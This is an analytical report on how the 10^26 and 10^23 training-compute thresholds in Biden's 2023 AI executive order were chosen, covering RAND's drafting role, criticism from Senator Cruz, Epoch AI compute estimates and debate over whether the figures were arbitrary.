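Axios' *Draft AI executive order features civil rights, immigration* (2023) contains the best evidence about the thresholds. Axios reported that models requiring more than a certain amount of computing power "would be considered malicious" until the Commerce Secretary had evaluated the technical conditions. This misstates section 4.2(c), under which such models would count as having abilities *useful for* malicious cyber activity. But the article does show that, a week before Biden signed the order, the draft already set an interim number to be followed by a decision from the Commerce Department.

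Axios didn't print the number, and its short article doesn't mention a lower limit for biological models. None of the coverage of the draft is known to include the figures, so it doesn't show whether they changed in the final week. They could have changed then, because Biden met his aides in the Oval Office on Thursday 26 October to review and finalise the order. The meeting was planned for 30 minutes and lasted 70. Boak and O'Brien, who reported this, don't describe any changes that came out of it.

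### RAND's part in the drafting

In December 2023, Politico published an article by Brendan Bordelon on RAND's role in the order. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, summarised its findings in a letter to Matheny on 13 September 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to Cruz, Politico reported that a senior information scientist at RAND and other staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, which contains all three thresholds.

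Again according to Cruz's summary, Matheny said a few days before Biden signed the order that RAND was helping the White House with it. A RAND spokesperson later described the work as initial recommendations for some of the provisions, which Cruz thought was an attempt to play down RAND's role. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) quotes Jeffrey Hiday, a RAND spokesperson who may be the same person, as saying that RAND carries out research and shares its "analysis and expertise with policymakers".

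Both sides therefore agree that RAND contributed but disagree about how much. "Initial recommendations" and "substantial" drafts may describe the same documents, because an outside expert can recommend a provision by writing it in full for officials to change. DailyAI, which was also summarising Politico, went further and wrote that RAND's work included "drafting the final documents". Cruz's account of the Politico article doesn't support this, so DailyAI's wording is weak evidence that RAND controlled the final text.

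None of these accounts establishes that RAND's drafts contained the thresholds. It is reasonable to infer that they contained 10^26, because RAND reportedly worked on the section that contains the number, and Matheny and Alstott had both already proposed it to Congress. RAND is therefore the most likely known route by which 10^26 entered the order, although Buchanan's group could have reached the same figure independently.

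The inference is weaker for the other two thresholds, because neither appears in RAND's public proposals. If RAND's staff supplied them, they sent the White House something different from what they told Congress. They may have done so, since written drafts need more precision than testimony, but someone else may equally have supplied those numbers.

Cruz gave Matheny until 27 September 2024 to explain RAND's role in detail and to name everyone at RAND who had worked on the order or advised the government about it. If RAND answered, its reply doesn't appear to be public.

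### Alstott's recommendations and the signed order

Cruz also wrote that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" in Alstott's testimony. The recommendations on AI models and clusters are enough to test this:

| Subject | Alstott, September 2023 | The order, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Security of large models | Developers must protect them from theft | Developers must report how they protect them |
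| Testing of large models | Independent assessment of the threat to national security | Developers must report the results of their own red-team tests |
| Models that fail | The government could hold up development and release | No such power in section 4.2 |
| Large clusters | Owners must report and secure them | Owners must report them, with their location and computing power |
| Users of large clusters | Identity checks on anyone running a very large computation | Reports on certain foreign customers of cloud companies |

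Cruz's claim is only loosely true. The order deals with most of the subjects in the table, and its section 4.4 covers the screening of synthetic DNA, which Alstott had also raised. But it omits his most far-reaching proposal, the power to hold back an unsafe model. A company that complied with section 4.2 could report an alarming test result and still release the model.

According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on using such thresholds in regulation, the duty to report still gave companies a strong incentive to secure and red-team their models, because a company with nothing to report would look irresponsible. Buchanan said that the order "doesn't limit what they can develop" and that it held companies accountable for "actually doing the safety tests", which describes its practical effect better than its legal wording.

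Cruz also overstated the order's reach. He wrote that it let officials monitor "all companies developing, or even considering developing, an AI model", and his description of section 4 leaves out the thresholds. Most AI developers were far below them. According to *Training Compute Thresholds*, no model had officially passed the threshold of 10^26 operations as of July 2024.

The order resembles Alstott's testimony too loosely to show that the White House simply adopted RAND's text. If White House staff started from a RAND draft that resembled the testimony, they or their lawyers removed its strongest powers, possibly because Biden was relying on the Defense Production Act's power to gather information. Alternatively, RAND may have offered the White House a milder scheme that fitted existing law.

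### The charge of donor influence

Cruz's larger complaint was that RAND had ties to companies that would benefit from the order. He pointed out that Matheny was a member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helped oversee the company. Tasha McCauley, who had an adjunct post at RAND, had sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. RAND had also received $16 million in 2023 from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, for work on the risks of advanced AI.

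Cruz wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies". Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. But Moskovitz did have a stake in Anthropic, so RAND's donor had a financial connection to one of the companies that the order would cover.

DailyAI reported a different criticism of the same funding. Critics feared it would draw RAND's attention away from existing problems such as racial bias and copyright, because Open Philanthropy is associated with effective altruism. That movement tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and many of its supporters worry about catastrophes caused by AI. The order as a whole did address existing problems, since the October draft contained measures against discrimination in hiring, housing and lending, according to Axios. The criticism applies more strongly to the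 three thresholds, which were meant for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

It is debatable whether the thresholds helped established companies. So few developers could afford to train a model with 10^26 operations that the duty to report would fall first on the companies Cruz thought it protected, while their smaller competitors would have no reports to file. Cruz could reply that ambitious competitors would eventually reach the threshold too, and would find the paperwork harder than companies with large legal departments would. That is a fair concern about fixed limits, but it doesn't show that a donor or company had asked for this threshold.

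The dispute resurfaced in April 2026, when the Washington Examiner published *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The newspaper had obtained documents about Buchanan's appointment through a freedom of information request. They show that Matheny, who held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022, brought Buchanan in under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets the government borrow specialists from universities and other organisations. Matheny assigned him to help with AI policy.

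Both men came from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Matheny had founded. Open Philanthropy gave the centre $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021. The Examiner noted that some people saw this arrangement as a conflict of interest. In 2024 Cruz had written to federal agencies that such appointments might be shaping policy to suit "their organizations' funders and not the American people".

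The documents show that Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits, but the federal government reimbursed it every month. On that evidence, taxpayers paid for his work at the White House, which weakens the charge that Open Philanthropy did. The Washington Examiner also acknowledged that links to the centre didn't mean its donors had dictated anyone's opinions, since donors often choose people who already agree with them.

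Buchanan told the newspaper that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. In the ChinaTalk interview a few months earlier, he had disclosed that he was advising Anthropic and other companies. He said this after leaving government, and it isn't evidence of an arrangement with Anthropic in 2023. He also called lobbying an undeniable part of how Washington makes decisions, but said his colleagues had pushed back against much of it.

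The documents show that Matheny, who headed RAND in 2023, had earlier recruited Buchanan, who became Biden's AI adviser. Matheny could easily have brought RAND's proposals to him. It is unknown whether he used that connection to suggest a threshold. The policy the Examiner traced to Buchanan was the restriction of chip exports to China, and its article doesn't mention the thresholds.

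## Why 10^26 operations for general models

The only reason officials gave for the threshold of 10^26 operations was that no existing model reached it and the next generation probably would. They gave it in briefings and aren't known to have shown any figures. Outside estimates support the claim about existing models, since the largest of them, GPT-4, took roughly a fifth of that amount. The forecast was less accurate, since the first model that outsiders estimate to have passed 10^26 came out in February 2025, four weeks after Trump revoked the order.

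### What officials said

The most direct evidence is in CIO Dive's report on the signing, the one that gave the threshold in the wrong unit. A senior administration official told CIO Dive that the threshold "will not catch any system currently on the market" and was a "primarily forward-looking action for the next generation of models". The official began with "My understanding is", which sounds more like someone passing on what colleagues had said than the person who chose the number. An official also said that the White House had not considered restrictions on systems already public, such as removing them from the market.

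The remark that current models "wouldn't be captured", which Morrison Foerster repeated, comes from TIME's *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (2023). TIME was paraphrasing Paul Scharre of CNAS, who attended a virtual briefing before the order came out and recounted what an unnamed official said there. According to TIME's paraphrase, the next generation of state-of-the-art models "likely would" be captured. Scharre also wrote in CNAS's commentary that officials had set the number "with the aim of capturing future systems but not existing ones". Both reports rely on Scharre, so they count as one piece of evidence. CIO Dive's quotation supports them, although it may come from the same official.

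According to Morrison Foerster, MIT Technology Review reported that a White House spokesperson said the mandate would "apply to all future commercial AI models in the US". That can't be literally true, because the order exempted commercial models below the thresholds. The spokesperson may have meant all future models above the thresholds, and the word "future" is at least consistent with what the other officials said.

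None of these officials explained why the threshold should be five times the training compute of the largest model rather than two or fifty times. They also didn't say whose estimates they had used.

### The margin above existing models

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, estimates how much computation developers used for large models. It puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 operations, based on the hardware and the length of the training run. Those details leaked, because OpenAI hadn't published them. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data that point to around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days. Nvidia gives the A100 a peak speed of 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so 95 days at full speed would come to

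25,000 × (8.2 × 10^6 seconds) × (3.12 × 10^14) ≈ 6.4 × 10^25 operations.

Epoch AI's estimate is about a third of this. A utilisation of 33% would explain the difference and is close to the 30% that Tim Fist called typical.

The table compares GPT-4 with other large models of the time, including two that developers announced within weeks of the signing.

| Model | Date | Estimated training operations | How many times larger 10^26 is |
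|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 318 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 4.8 |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | May 2023 | Probably below 10^25 | Probably over 10 |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | July 2023 | Probably below 10^25 | Probably over 10 |
| Falcon-180B (Technology Innovation Institute) | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 26 |
| *The order* | *30 October 2023* | | |
| Inflection-2 (Inflection AI) | November 2023 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 10 |
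| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2 |

The figure for Falcon-180B is from *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), an earlier Epoch AI report. The entries for PaLM 2 and Claude 2 are inferences. Epoch AI searched for every model with at least 10^25 operations and listed neither, but it also found 22 models that it thought were below that threshold but couldn't rule out.

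GPT-4 was therefore the only model on the market that came near the threshold, and the officials' claim depends mostly on that one estimate. Epoch AI describes the most reliable estimates in its database as accurate within a factor of 3, and the next grade as accurate within a factor of 10. If GPT-4 took three times as much computation as Epoch AI estimates, its total was 6.3 × 10^25, still below the threshold, but five times as much would put it above. Officials may have had better information from OpenAI, which had negotiated voluntary commitments with them that summer, but there is no public record of this.

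People who followed the subject closely gave different estimates of how far the threshold was above GPT-4. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told a House subcommittee in December 2023 that it was "roughly two orders of magnitude" above GPT-4 (Hammond (2023), in *White House Policy on AI*). That would mean GPT-4 took about 10^24 operations, which is very unlikely because Falcon-180B took more. Scharre's figure of about 2 × 10^25, also based on leaks, agrees with Epoch AI's.

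### When models passed the threshold

In October 2023 it was possible to estimate when a model would pass 10^26. Starting from GPT-4, the number of doublings needed was

log₂(10^26 ÷ 2.1 × 10^25) ≈ 2.25.

The date then depends on how long each doubling takes, and experts' estimates differed. TIME, citing Epoch AI, reported that training compute had doubled every six months over the previous decade. Scharre put the doubling time at roughly ten months. Starting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, training compute would cross the threshold in about April 2024 at the faster rate and in January 2025 at the slower one. Rahman and colleagues still expected the top models to pass the threshold during 2024 if training compute kept growing fourfold each year, equivalent to doubling every six months.

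As far as outsiders can tell, no company released a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Among the models for which Epoch AI has a figure, Gemini 1.0 Ultra remained the largest by training compute all year. GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B each took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet took about 3.6 × 10^25. On 17 February 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok-3, which took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations. That was about nine times the figure for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which had held the record for fourteen months.

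Scharre's slower rate predicted when the first model would pass the threshold to within a few weeks, partly by luck. The faster rate better predicted how much computation the largest model would take by February 2025. Grok-3 took about 22 times as much computation as GPT-4 and came 23 months later, which is nearly fivefold growth a year. Hammond got the margin wrong but correctly predicted that no company would deploy a model above the threshold for "a year or more".

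No model known to have been released while the order was in force had passed the threshold, but xAI's training of Grok-3 had probably passed it by the time the order was revoked on 20 January. If xAI had done only 10^26 operations by that day, it would have had to do the other 3.6 × 10^26 in the 28 days before the release. At 30% utilisation and the chip speed implied by Morrison Foerster's conversion, this would have taken about 250,000 H100s, with no time left for testing. For comparison, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips in total at the time, according to Transformer. The reporting duty in section 4.2(a) also covered planned training runs, and xAI had certainly planned to pass 10^26 by then. xAI isn't known to have said whether it reported the run.

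OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which came out ten days after Grok-3, may be another case. Epoch AI's list puts it at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses a cost of around $200 million for GPT-4.5's main training, and puts Grok 4, a run of about 5 × 10^26 operations, at around $500 million. If OpenAI paid the same price per operation, GPT-4.5 took about 2 × 10^26 operations, which is three times the listed figure and above the threshold.

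It is also unclear whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, passed 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.5 × 10^26, with a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. As of September 2026, Epoch AI still described Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run. Leading companies often publish too little for a direct estimate, so there may be larger runs that outsiders can't measure.

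At least three models, Grok-3, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4, have published training compute estimates above 10^26 operations. The real number is probably higher. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median projection of 10 notable models above the threshold by 2026 and around 30 by the start of 2027. These are extrapolations from May 2025, and they range widely, from about 10 such models by 2027 in the report's conservative scenario to about 80 in its aggressive one.

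### Why the exact power of ten mattered

If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, it takes about 17 months to grow tenfold. At Scharre's slower rate, it takes 33 months. The order was in force for less than 15 months, so setting the threshold one power of ten higher or lower could determine whether the order covered several generations of models or none.

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has 33 models trained with an estimated 10^25 operations or more, and includes a specific figure for 25 of them.

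| Threshold | Models with a figure at or above it, mid-2025 | Effect on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 (the EU's) | 25 | Covered |
| 3 × 10^25 | 12 | Exempt, by a factor of 1.4 |
| 10^26 (the order's) | 2 | Exempt, by a factor of 4.8 |
| 10^27 | 0 | Exempt, by a factor of 48 |

A threshold of 3 × 10^25, roughly halfway between 10^25 and 10^26 on a logarithmic scale, would have come closer to what officials said they wanted. It would have exempted GPT-4 and covered Gemini 1.0 Ultra within six weeks of the signing. In 2024 it would have covered GPT-4o, Llama 3.1-405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while xAI's Grok-2 was right at the limit. Most people would call these 2024 models the next generation after those of 2023, but none of them reached 10^26.

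However, a threshold of 3 × 10^25 would have left too little margin for error in Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which depends on leaks. If the true figure had been only 50% higher, GPT-4 would have been over the limit, and the officials' assurance about existing products would have been wrong. A threshold of 5 × 10^25 would have been safer for GPT-4 but would have left Gemini 1.0 Ultra on the borderline. Officials could have settled the matter by asking OpenAI and Google for their totals in confidence, and they may have done so before choosing 10^26.

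A threshold of 10^27 would also have met the aim of exempting every existing model. But it would have covered no model that Epoch AI knew of by September 2026, so nobody could have said that it would cover the next generation. You, writing in late 2025, did not expect a new run of that size until 2027. For an official who wanted a round number, 10^26 was the only power of ten that even loosely met both parts of the stated aim.

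The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, uses a threshold ten times lower, 10^25 operations, to identify general-purpose models that pose "systemic risks". GPT-4 was already over that threshold, so the law covered products already on sale when it passed. The real gap between the two thresholds is wider than a factor of ten because the EU also counts fine-tuning and the generation of artificial data. Estimates of training compute usually include only the final pre-training run, as the Institute for Law & AI notes. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which the model learns from a large, general body of data.

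The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 covers many more developers. Epoch AI's 33 models above it include some from Mistral in France, Zhipu and Huawei in China, and the Saudi oil company Aramco, none of which had a model estimated above 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives a range of 103 to 306 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. But the difference between the two thresholds is largely one of timing, because a company below 10^26 in one year could expect to reach it a year or two later. If Epoch AI's median projection is right, about as many models will be above 10^26 at the start of 2027 as were above 10^25 in mid-2025.

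### Unknown risks and existing products

A threshold above every existing model can have two justifications, which officials ran together and which don't always support the same number.

One reason concerns unknown risks. Nobody can be sure what a model larger than any existing one will be able to do, because nobody has tested one. Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who attended the same briefing as Scharre, told TIME that companies were telling the government they didn't know what their systems could do and that the systems might be dangerous. She described the order as the government's response that it had to be better informed.

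Some evidence suggests that new abilities can appear suddenly as models grow. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of arithmetic during OpenAI's development of GPT-3. The early, smaller models got almost no problems right, but at about 2 × 10^22 operations the scores jumped well above chance, and they kept improving as the models grew. Critics reply that such jumps come from the scoring, because steady improvement looks sudden when a test gives no credit for nearly right answers. The Institute answers that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter, since an answer to a mathematics problem is either right or wrong. The same could apply to instructions for making a weapon.

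This supports looking closely at each new scale of model, but it doesn't suggest that anything special happens at 10^26. An official who cared only about unknown risks would have put the threshold just above the largest model anyone had tested. Gemini 1.0 Ultra took more than twice as much computation as GPT-4, so its scale was also untested, but the order let Google train and release it without a report.

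The other justification is that a threshold above all existing models means no company has to file reports on something it already sells. This had legal as well as commercial advantages. Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Air Force, told TIME that using the Defense Production Act to force disclosure was "very aggressive" and open to challenge in court. A company with no model over the threshold would initially have had less reason to challenge the requirement. No official is known to have cited this legal advantage as a reason for the threshold, but government lawyers probably noticed it.

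Protecting existing products required a minimum threshold but no maximum, so that goal alone would have allowed 10^27 or even 10^30. Addressing unknown risks required a maximum, because the threshold had to be low enough to cover the next model. In October 2023, a threshold between GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 operations and Gemini 1.0 Ultra's 5.0 × 10^25 would have met both goals. By choosing 10^26, the White House gave up some coverage of new models to be more certain that it wouldn't burden existing ones.

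The two justifications also lead to different ways of updating the threshold. Rahman and colleagues wrote that thresholds may have to rise to stay focused on the most advanced models. Otherwise a threshold that once affected two or three companies will eventually cover hundreds of ordinary products. Concern about unknown risks instead supports lowering the threshold over time, as Anderljung and colleagues had suggested. The order required regular updates but didn't specify whether the threshold should rise or fall.

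### Was the number arbitrary?

Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's research arm, argued against such thresholds in July 2024 in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker wrote that the relationship between training compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so there is no scientific support for treating a particular number as the point where danger begins. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* had already called the order's number "an arbitrary threshold". Supporters of the order also had doubts about the measure. Scharre told TIME that computing power was a "crude proxy" for what a model can do, and Hammond, who was impressed by the provisions on large models, conceded that dangerous abilities "do not necessarily correlate" with the scale of training.

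Officials wanted a threshold that existing models fell below and the next ones could reach, and 10^26 was a defensible choice for that purpose. The number was therefore not arbitrary in the sense of having no reason behind it, but Hooker is right that it was arbitrary in the sense of not being based on measured danger. Nobody is known to have presented evidence that a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations is more dangerous than one trained with 9 × 10^25, or that either is dangerous at all. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the Executive Order*, thought the White House had set the thresholds "reasonably and conservatively". That is compatible with Hooker's view, since officials can be cautious about whom a threshold burdens without having a scientific basis for it.

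The usual defence is that a threshold doesn't have to mark the start of danger. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* that regulators should use training compute as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then use other evidence, such as tests of what a model can do, to determine what its developer has to do. The Institute for Law & AI likewise calls a threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". The practical advantages that Anderljung and colleagues had listed suit this role, and the Institute adds that officials can check after training how much compute was used.

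The Institute, also known as LawAI, compared thresholds to speed limits in its comments on a draft report about AI policy in California. It argued that governments set speed limits even though a limit of 65 miles per hour is no more scientific than one of 66. The comparison is fair as a defense of choosing an exact number, but traffic engineers have a great deal of data on how crash risk rises with speed, and nobody had comparable data on training compute and serious harm from AI models. Hooker's criticism is more about the relationship between compute and harm than about the exact threshold.

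The filter argument fits the order better than it would fit a licensing law. Under section 4.2, passing 10^26 operations meant filing reports, so flagging a harmless model would have wasted only some of a company's time and money. But a filter can also miss a dangerous model because it is small, and the government then never takes the closer look that was supposed to correct for the crude measure. The defence of 10^26 therefore depends on the empirical claim that general models below it were unlikely to be very dangerous. In October 2023 this was plausible for models up to GPT-4's size, since the public had used GPT-4 for seven months without a catastrophe, but there was no such record for models between GPT-4 and the threshold.

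A known threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. Morrison Foerster expected some developers to do this, and noted that Nvidia had designed chips to fall right below the limits in the export controls. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists made a similar prediction to TIME, especially if reporting threatened companies' trade secrets. Epoch AI's figures for 2024 are consistent with this but are weak evidence for it, because the leading models all used between about 3 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 operations, and a company trying to avoid the threshold could have used up to 9 × 10^25. There are also simpler explanations for why the models used less.

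### Smaller training runs and more computing in use

One of those explanations is a shortage of chips. Josh You told Transformer that a run of 10^27 operations would have used about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them to run experiments and serve its customers. The other is that developers found cheaper ways to improve a model than enlarging its training run, which weakened the case for 10^26 more than the chip shortage did.

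According to research cited by the Institute for Law & AI, improvements in language model algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. If that rate held for the three years after the order, there would be four doublings, or a factor of 16. A developer in October 2026 could then match a 2023 model trained with 10^26 operations by using about 6 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold.

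A larger change began in September 2024 with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers create them with additional training after pre-training, called post-training. In an example from Epoch AI, a company might once have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training, but with the new methods it could get equal performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The tenfold saving on pre-training is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies from test to test.

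GPT-5 may have been trained with less than 10^26 operations, although it was more capable than any model of 2023. When OpenAI released it in August 2025, Epoch AI judged that it had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, which was itself under 10^26 if the lower estimate is right. Scientific American had predicted in 2023 that the order would probably apply to the next version of GPT. This was reasonable because OpenAI had used about 100 times more computation for each new generation, which would have put GPT-5 at around 10^27. Most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 were also below the threshold. According to Epoch AI, they took less than three times GPT-4's computation, or under about 6 × 10^25 operations.

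Some of the largest models were not the best. Transformer reported that Grok 4 had more pre-training than any other model at the time, but that testers didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. A regulator using 10^26 as a filter in 2025 would have examined Grok 4 but might have missed GPT-5.

Reasoning models also do more of their computing when people use them, and a training threshold doesn't count that compute. Two models with identical training compute can perform very differently if one uses far more compute to answer each question. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the compute used to run a popular system, added up across all its users, can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude.

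These changes weaken the argument from unknown risks, because a model can now have new abilities without a record amount of training compute. At first they did not weaken the argument about existing products, because companies could improve their products for longer without reaching the threshold, so it burdened even fewer companies than officials had expected. But if Epoch AI's median projection of 235 notable models above 10^26 by 2030 is right, a fixed threshold would by then cover many ordinary products.

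Training runs may also start growing again. Epoch AI expected in September 2025 that developers would soon use up the easy gains from post-training and that GPT-6 would need more training compute than GPT-4.5. Post-training compute had been growing so fast that it would soon make up a large share of the total. The order's lack of a rule for counting fine-tuning would then matter more, since two companies could count the same work differently and end up on opposite sides of 10^26. California, which reused the threshold in its own law, requires the California Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether and how to update it.

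## Why 10^23 operations for models trained on biological data

Nobody in the White House is known to have explained the lower threshold, 10^23 operations for a model trained on "primarily biological sequence data". Officials' comments to reporters about sparing existing models concerned the 10^26 threshold for general models. The most likely explanation is that biological models were far smaller than language models, so 10^26 would have missed all of them, and officials were especially worried about biological weapons at the time.

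### Small models and a specific danger

The closest thing to a published rationale came from outside the government. Three days after the signing, Tim Fist of CNAS wrote that the lower threshold made "a lot of sense" because narrow biological models were "a pretty clear way for someone to cause a lot of harm" in the near term. He cited a 2022 paper in which researchers used a drug-discovery system to generate toxic molecules instead. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the system, MegaSyn, produced tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in under six hours.

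MegaSyn shows that a narrow model can be dangerous, but it gives little support to this threshold. It designed chemical compounds, so it probably wouldn't have counted as a model of biological sequences, whatever its size.

Biology was also the danger that industry and government leaders talked about most. Bill Drexel, also of CNAS, recalled that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had told a Senate committee in July 2023 that AI tools might greatly speed up bioweapons efforts within two to three years. But Biden set the threshold before he had the assessment that might have justified it. Section 4.4 of the order told the Secretary of Defense to commission a National Academies study of how AI could increase biological risks, including those from models trained on biological data.

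The argument from size is stronger, and the amount of available data shows why. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, a study from January 2024, estimated that the main public databases held about 7 billion protein sequences. At an average of 200 amino acids each, and one token per amino acid, that is 1.4 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a developer who went through all of them once would reach 10^26 operations only with a model of about

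10^26 ÷ (6 × 1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 1.2 × 10^13 parameters,

or 12 trillion. The largest protein model in the study had 100 billion. DNA databases hold more data, and developers can reuse the same data several times, so this isn't a hard limit. Still, 10^26 would not have been a realistic threshold for biological models in 2023.

The White House could not have lowered the threshold to 10^23 for every model without covering ordinary language models. GPT-3 had passed that level in 2020, and Rahman and colleagues counted 81 models of all kinds above it by April 2024. To exclude ordinary language models, the drafters added a condition on the type of training data.

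### The missing precedent

The order is the earliest known document to set a separate compute threshold for biological models. An earlier proposal may exist, either in public or in the drafts that RAND reportedly sent to the White House.

Anderljung and colleagues had left narrow models to "more targeted regulation" because they were concerned about abilities that might surprise even a model's developers. Someone who trains a model to make a pathogen more virulent intends the harm, or can at least foresee it. They expected existing laws to cover the deliberate creation of dangerous narrow models and called it "appropriate and urgent" to amend any that didn't. They did not suggest that regulators identify these models by training compute.

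Alstott's proposal to screen synthetic DNA orders would have applied whether or not AI had designed the DNA, so it has no bearing on how much computation a model needs.

The drafters of the lower threshold therefore combined the compute threshold for general models with the worry about narrow biological ones, which had been separate ideas in public discussion. Anyone working on both parts of section 4 could have done this without a precedent.

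### Models near the threshold in October 2023

Unlike 10^26, the biological threshold was not above every existing model. In its study of nearly a hundred models, Epoch AI found one that was already over it when Biden signed the order. This was xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese biotech company BioMap. It has 100 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 1 trillion tokens, which gives

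6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^23 operations,

or six times the threshold.

The hardware provides a rough check on the estimate. BioMap and Tsinghua used 768 Nvidia A100 chips from 18 January to 30 June 2023. At peak speed, the chips could have carried out about 3.4 × 10^24 operations in those 163 days, so the estimate implies a utilisation of about 18%. That is low for a large training run, but a more typical 30% would put the total at about 10^24, even further over the threshold. The developers wrote in July 2023 that training was continuing, so the final total may be higher.

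*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also reported one model over the biological threshold in February 2024. That figure came from Epoch AI's study, so it isn't an independent count.

The leading American model, Meta's ESM-2, was probably just under the threshold. Epoch AI's study put its largest version, with 15 billion parameters, only at "1e22 FLOP or more", but later figures allow a closer estimate. Melissa Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025) gives 2.25 × 10^24 operations for the model Evo 2 and describes it as double the size of ESM3, the successor to ESM-2. Size here must mean training compute, since Evo 2 has fewer parameters than ESM3, so ESM3 took about 1.1 × 10^24 operations. NVIDIA's *EvolutionaryScale Debuts With ESM3 Generative AI Model for Protein Design* puts ESM3's compute at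 roughly 25 times that of ESM-2, which would mean ESM-2 took about 4.5 × 10^22 operations.

| Model | Developer | Date | Estimated training operations | Relative to 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | Meta | 2022 | About 4.5 × 10^22 | Just under half |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | BioMap and Tsinghua University | July 2023 | 6 × 10^23 | 6 times |
| *The order* | | *30 October 2023* | | |
| ESM3 | EvolutionaryScale | June 2024 | About 1.1 × 10^24 | 11 times |
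| Evo 2 | Arc Institute | February 2025 | 2.25 × 10^24 | 22 times |

The figure for ESM-2 is rough because it combines two rounded comparisons. In its study, Epoch AI describes xTrimoPGLM-100B as only "a few-fold larger" than models such as ESM-2, which would put ESM-2 nearer to the threshold than this figure does. But Epoch AI didn't count ESM-2 as over the threshold.

If the estimate is about right, 10^23 was the next power of ten above the largest American biological model, just as 10^26 was for GPT-4. The drafters may have used the same method for both thresholds and either not known about xTrimoPGLM-100B or ignored it. The US government couldn't realistically have made the Chinese company and university behind that model file reports, so the drafters had little reason to set the threshold above it. Alternatively, someone may have divided 10^26 by a thousand. By these estimates, GPT-4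 took about 470 times as much computation as ESM-2, so both methods lead to the same round number.

### Models that passed it later

The biological threshold covered the next generation of models better than the 10^26 threshold did. Of the models released while the order was in force, ESM3 exceeded the biological threshold, but no general model is known to have exceeded 10^26 operations. ESM3 came out in June 2024, about eight months after the signing.

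EvolutionaryScale, a start-up founded by former Meta researchers, isn't known to have said whether it reported ESM3. It apparently had to report the model, unless the duty covered only dual-use foundation models. ESM3, with 98 billion parameters, was large enough to be one, as were the other two models above the threshold, which have 40 billion and 100 billion. But a protein model may be too narrow to fit the definition.

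Evo 2, the Arc Institute's DNA model, came out in February 2025, after Trump had revoked the order. The order might not have covered it anyway, because only companies had to report models and the Arc Institute is a research organisation. This limit matters more in biology than elsewhere in AI. In 2026, Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found that universities had produced the vast majority of publicly documented biological models, although companies had produced more of the prominent ones.

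Universities could probably also have afforded to train a model above the threshold. At the price assumed in *Training Compute Thresholds*, about $70 million for 10^26 operations, a run of 10^23 would cost about $70,000. Epoch AI's 2026 report gives a much higher estimate, in the "high millions of dollars" for 10^24 operations, which implies several hundred thousand dollars for 10^23. A well-funded laboratory could pay either sum. The argument that anyone who can pay for the training can also pay for the paperwork therefore works at 10^26 but is weak at 10^23.

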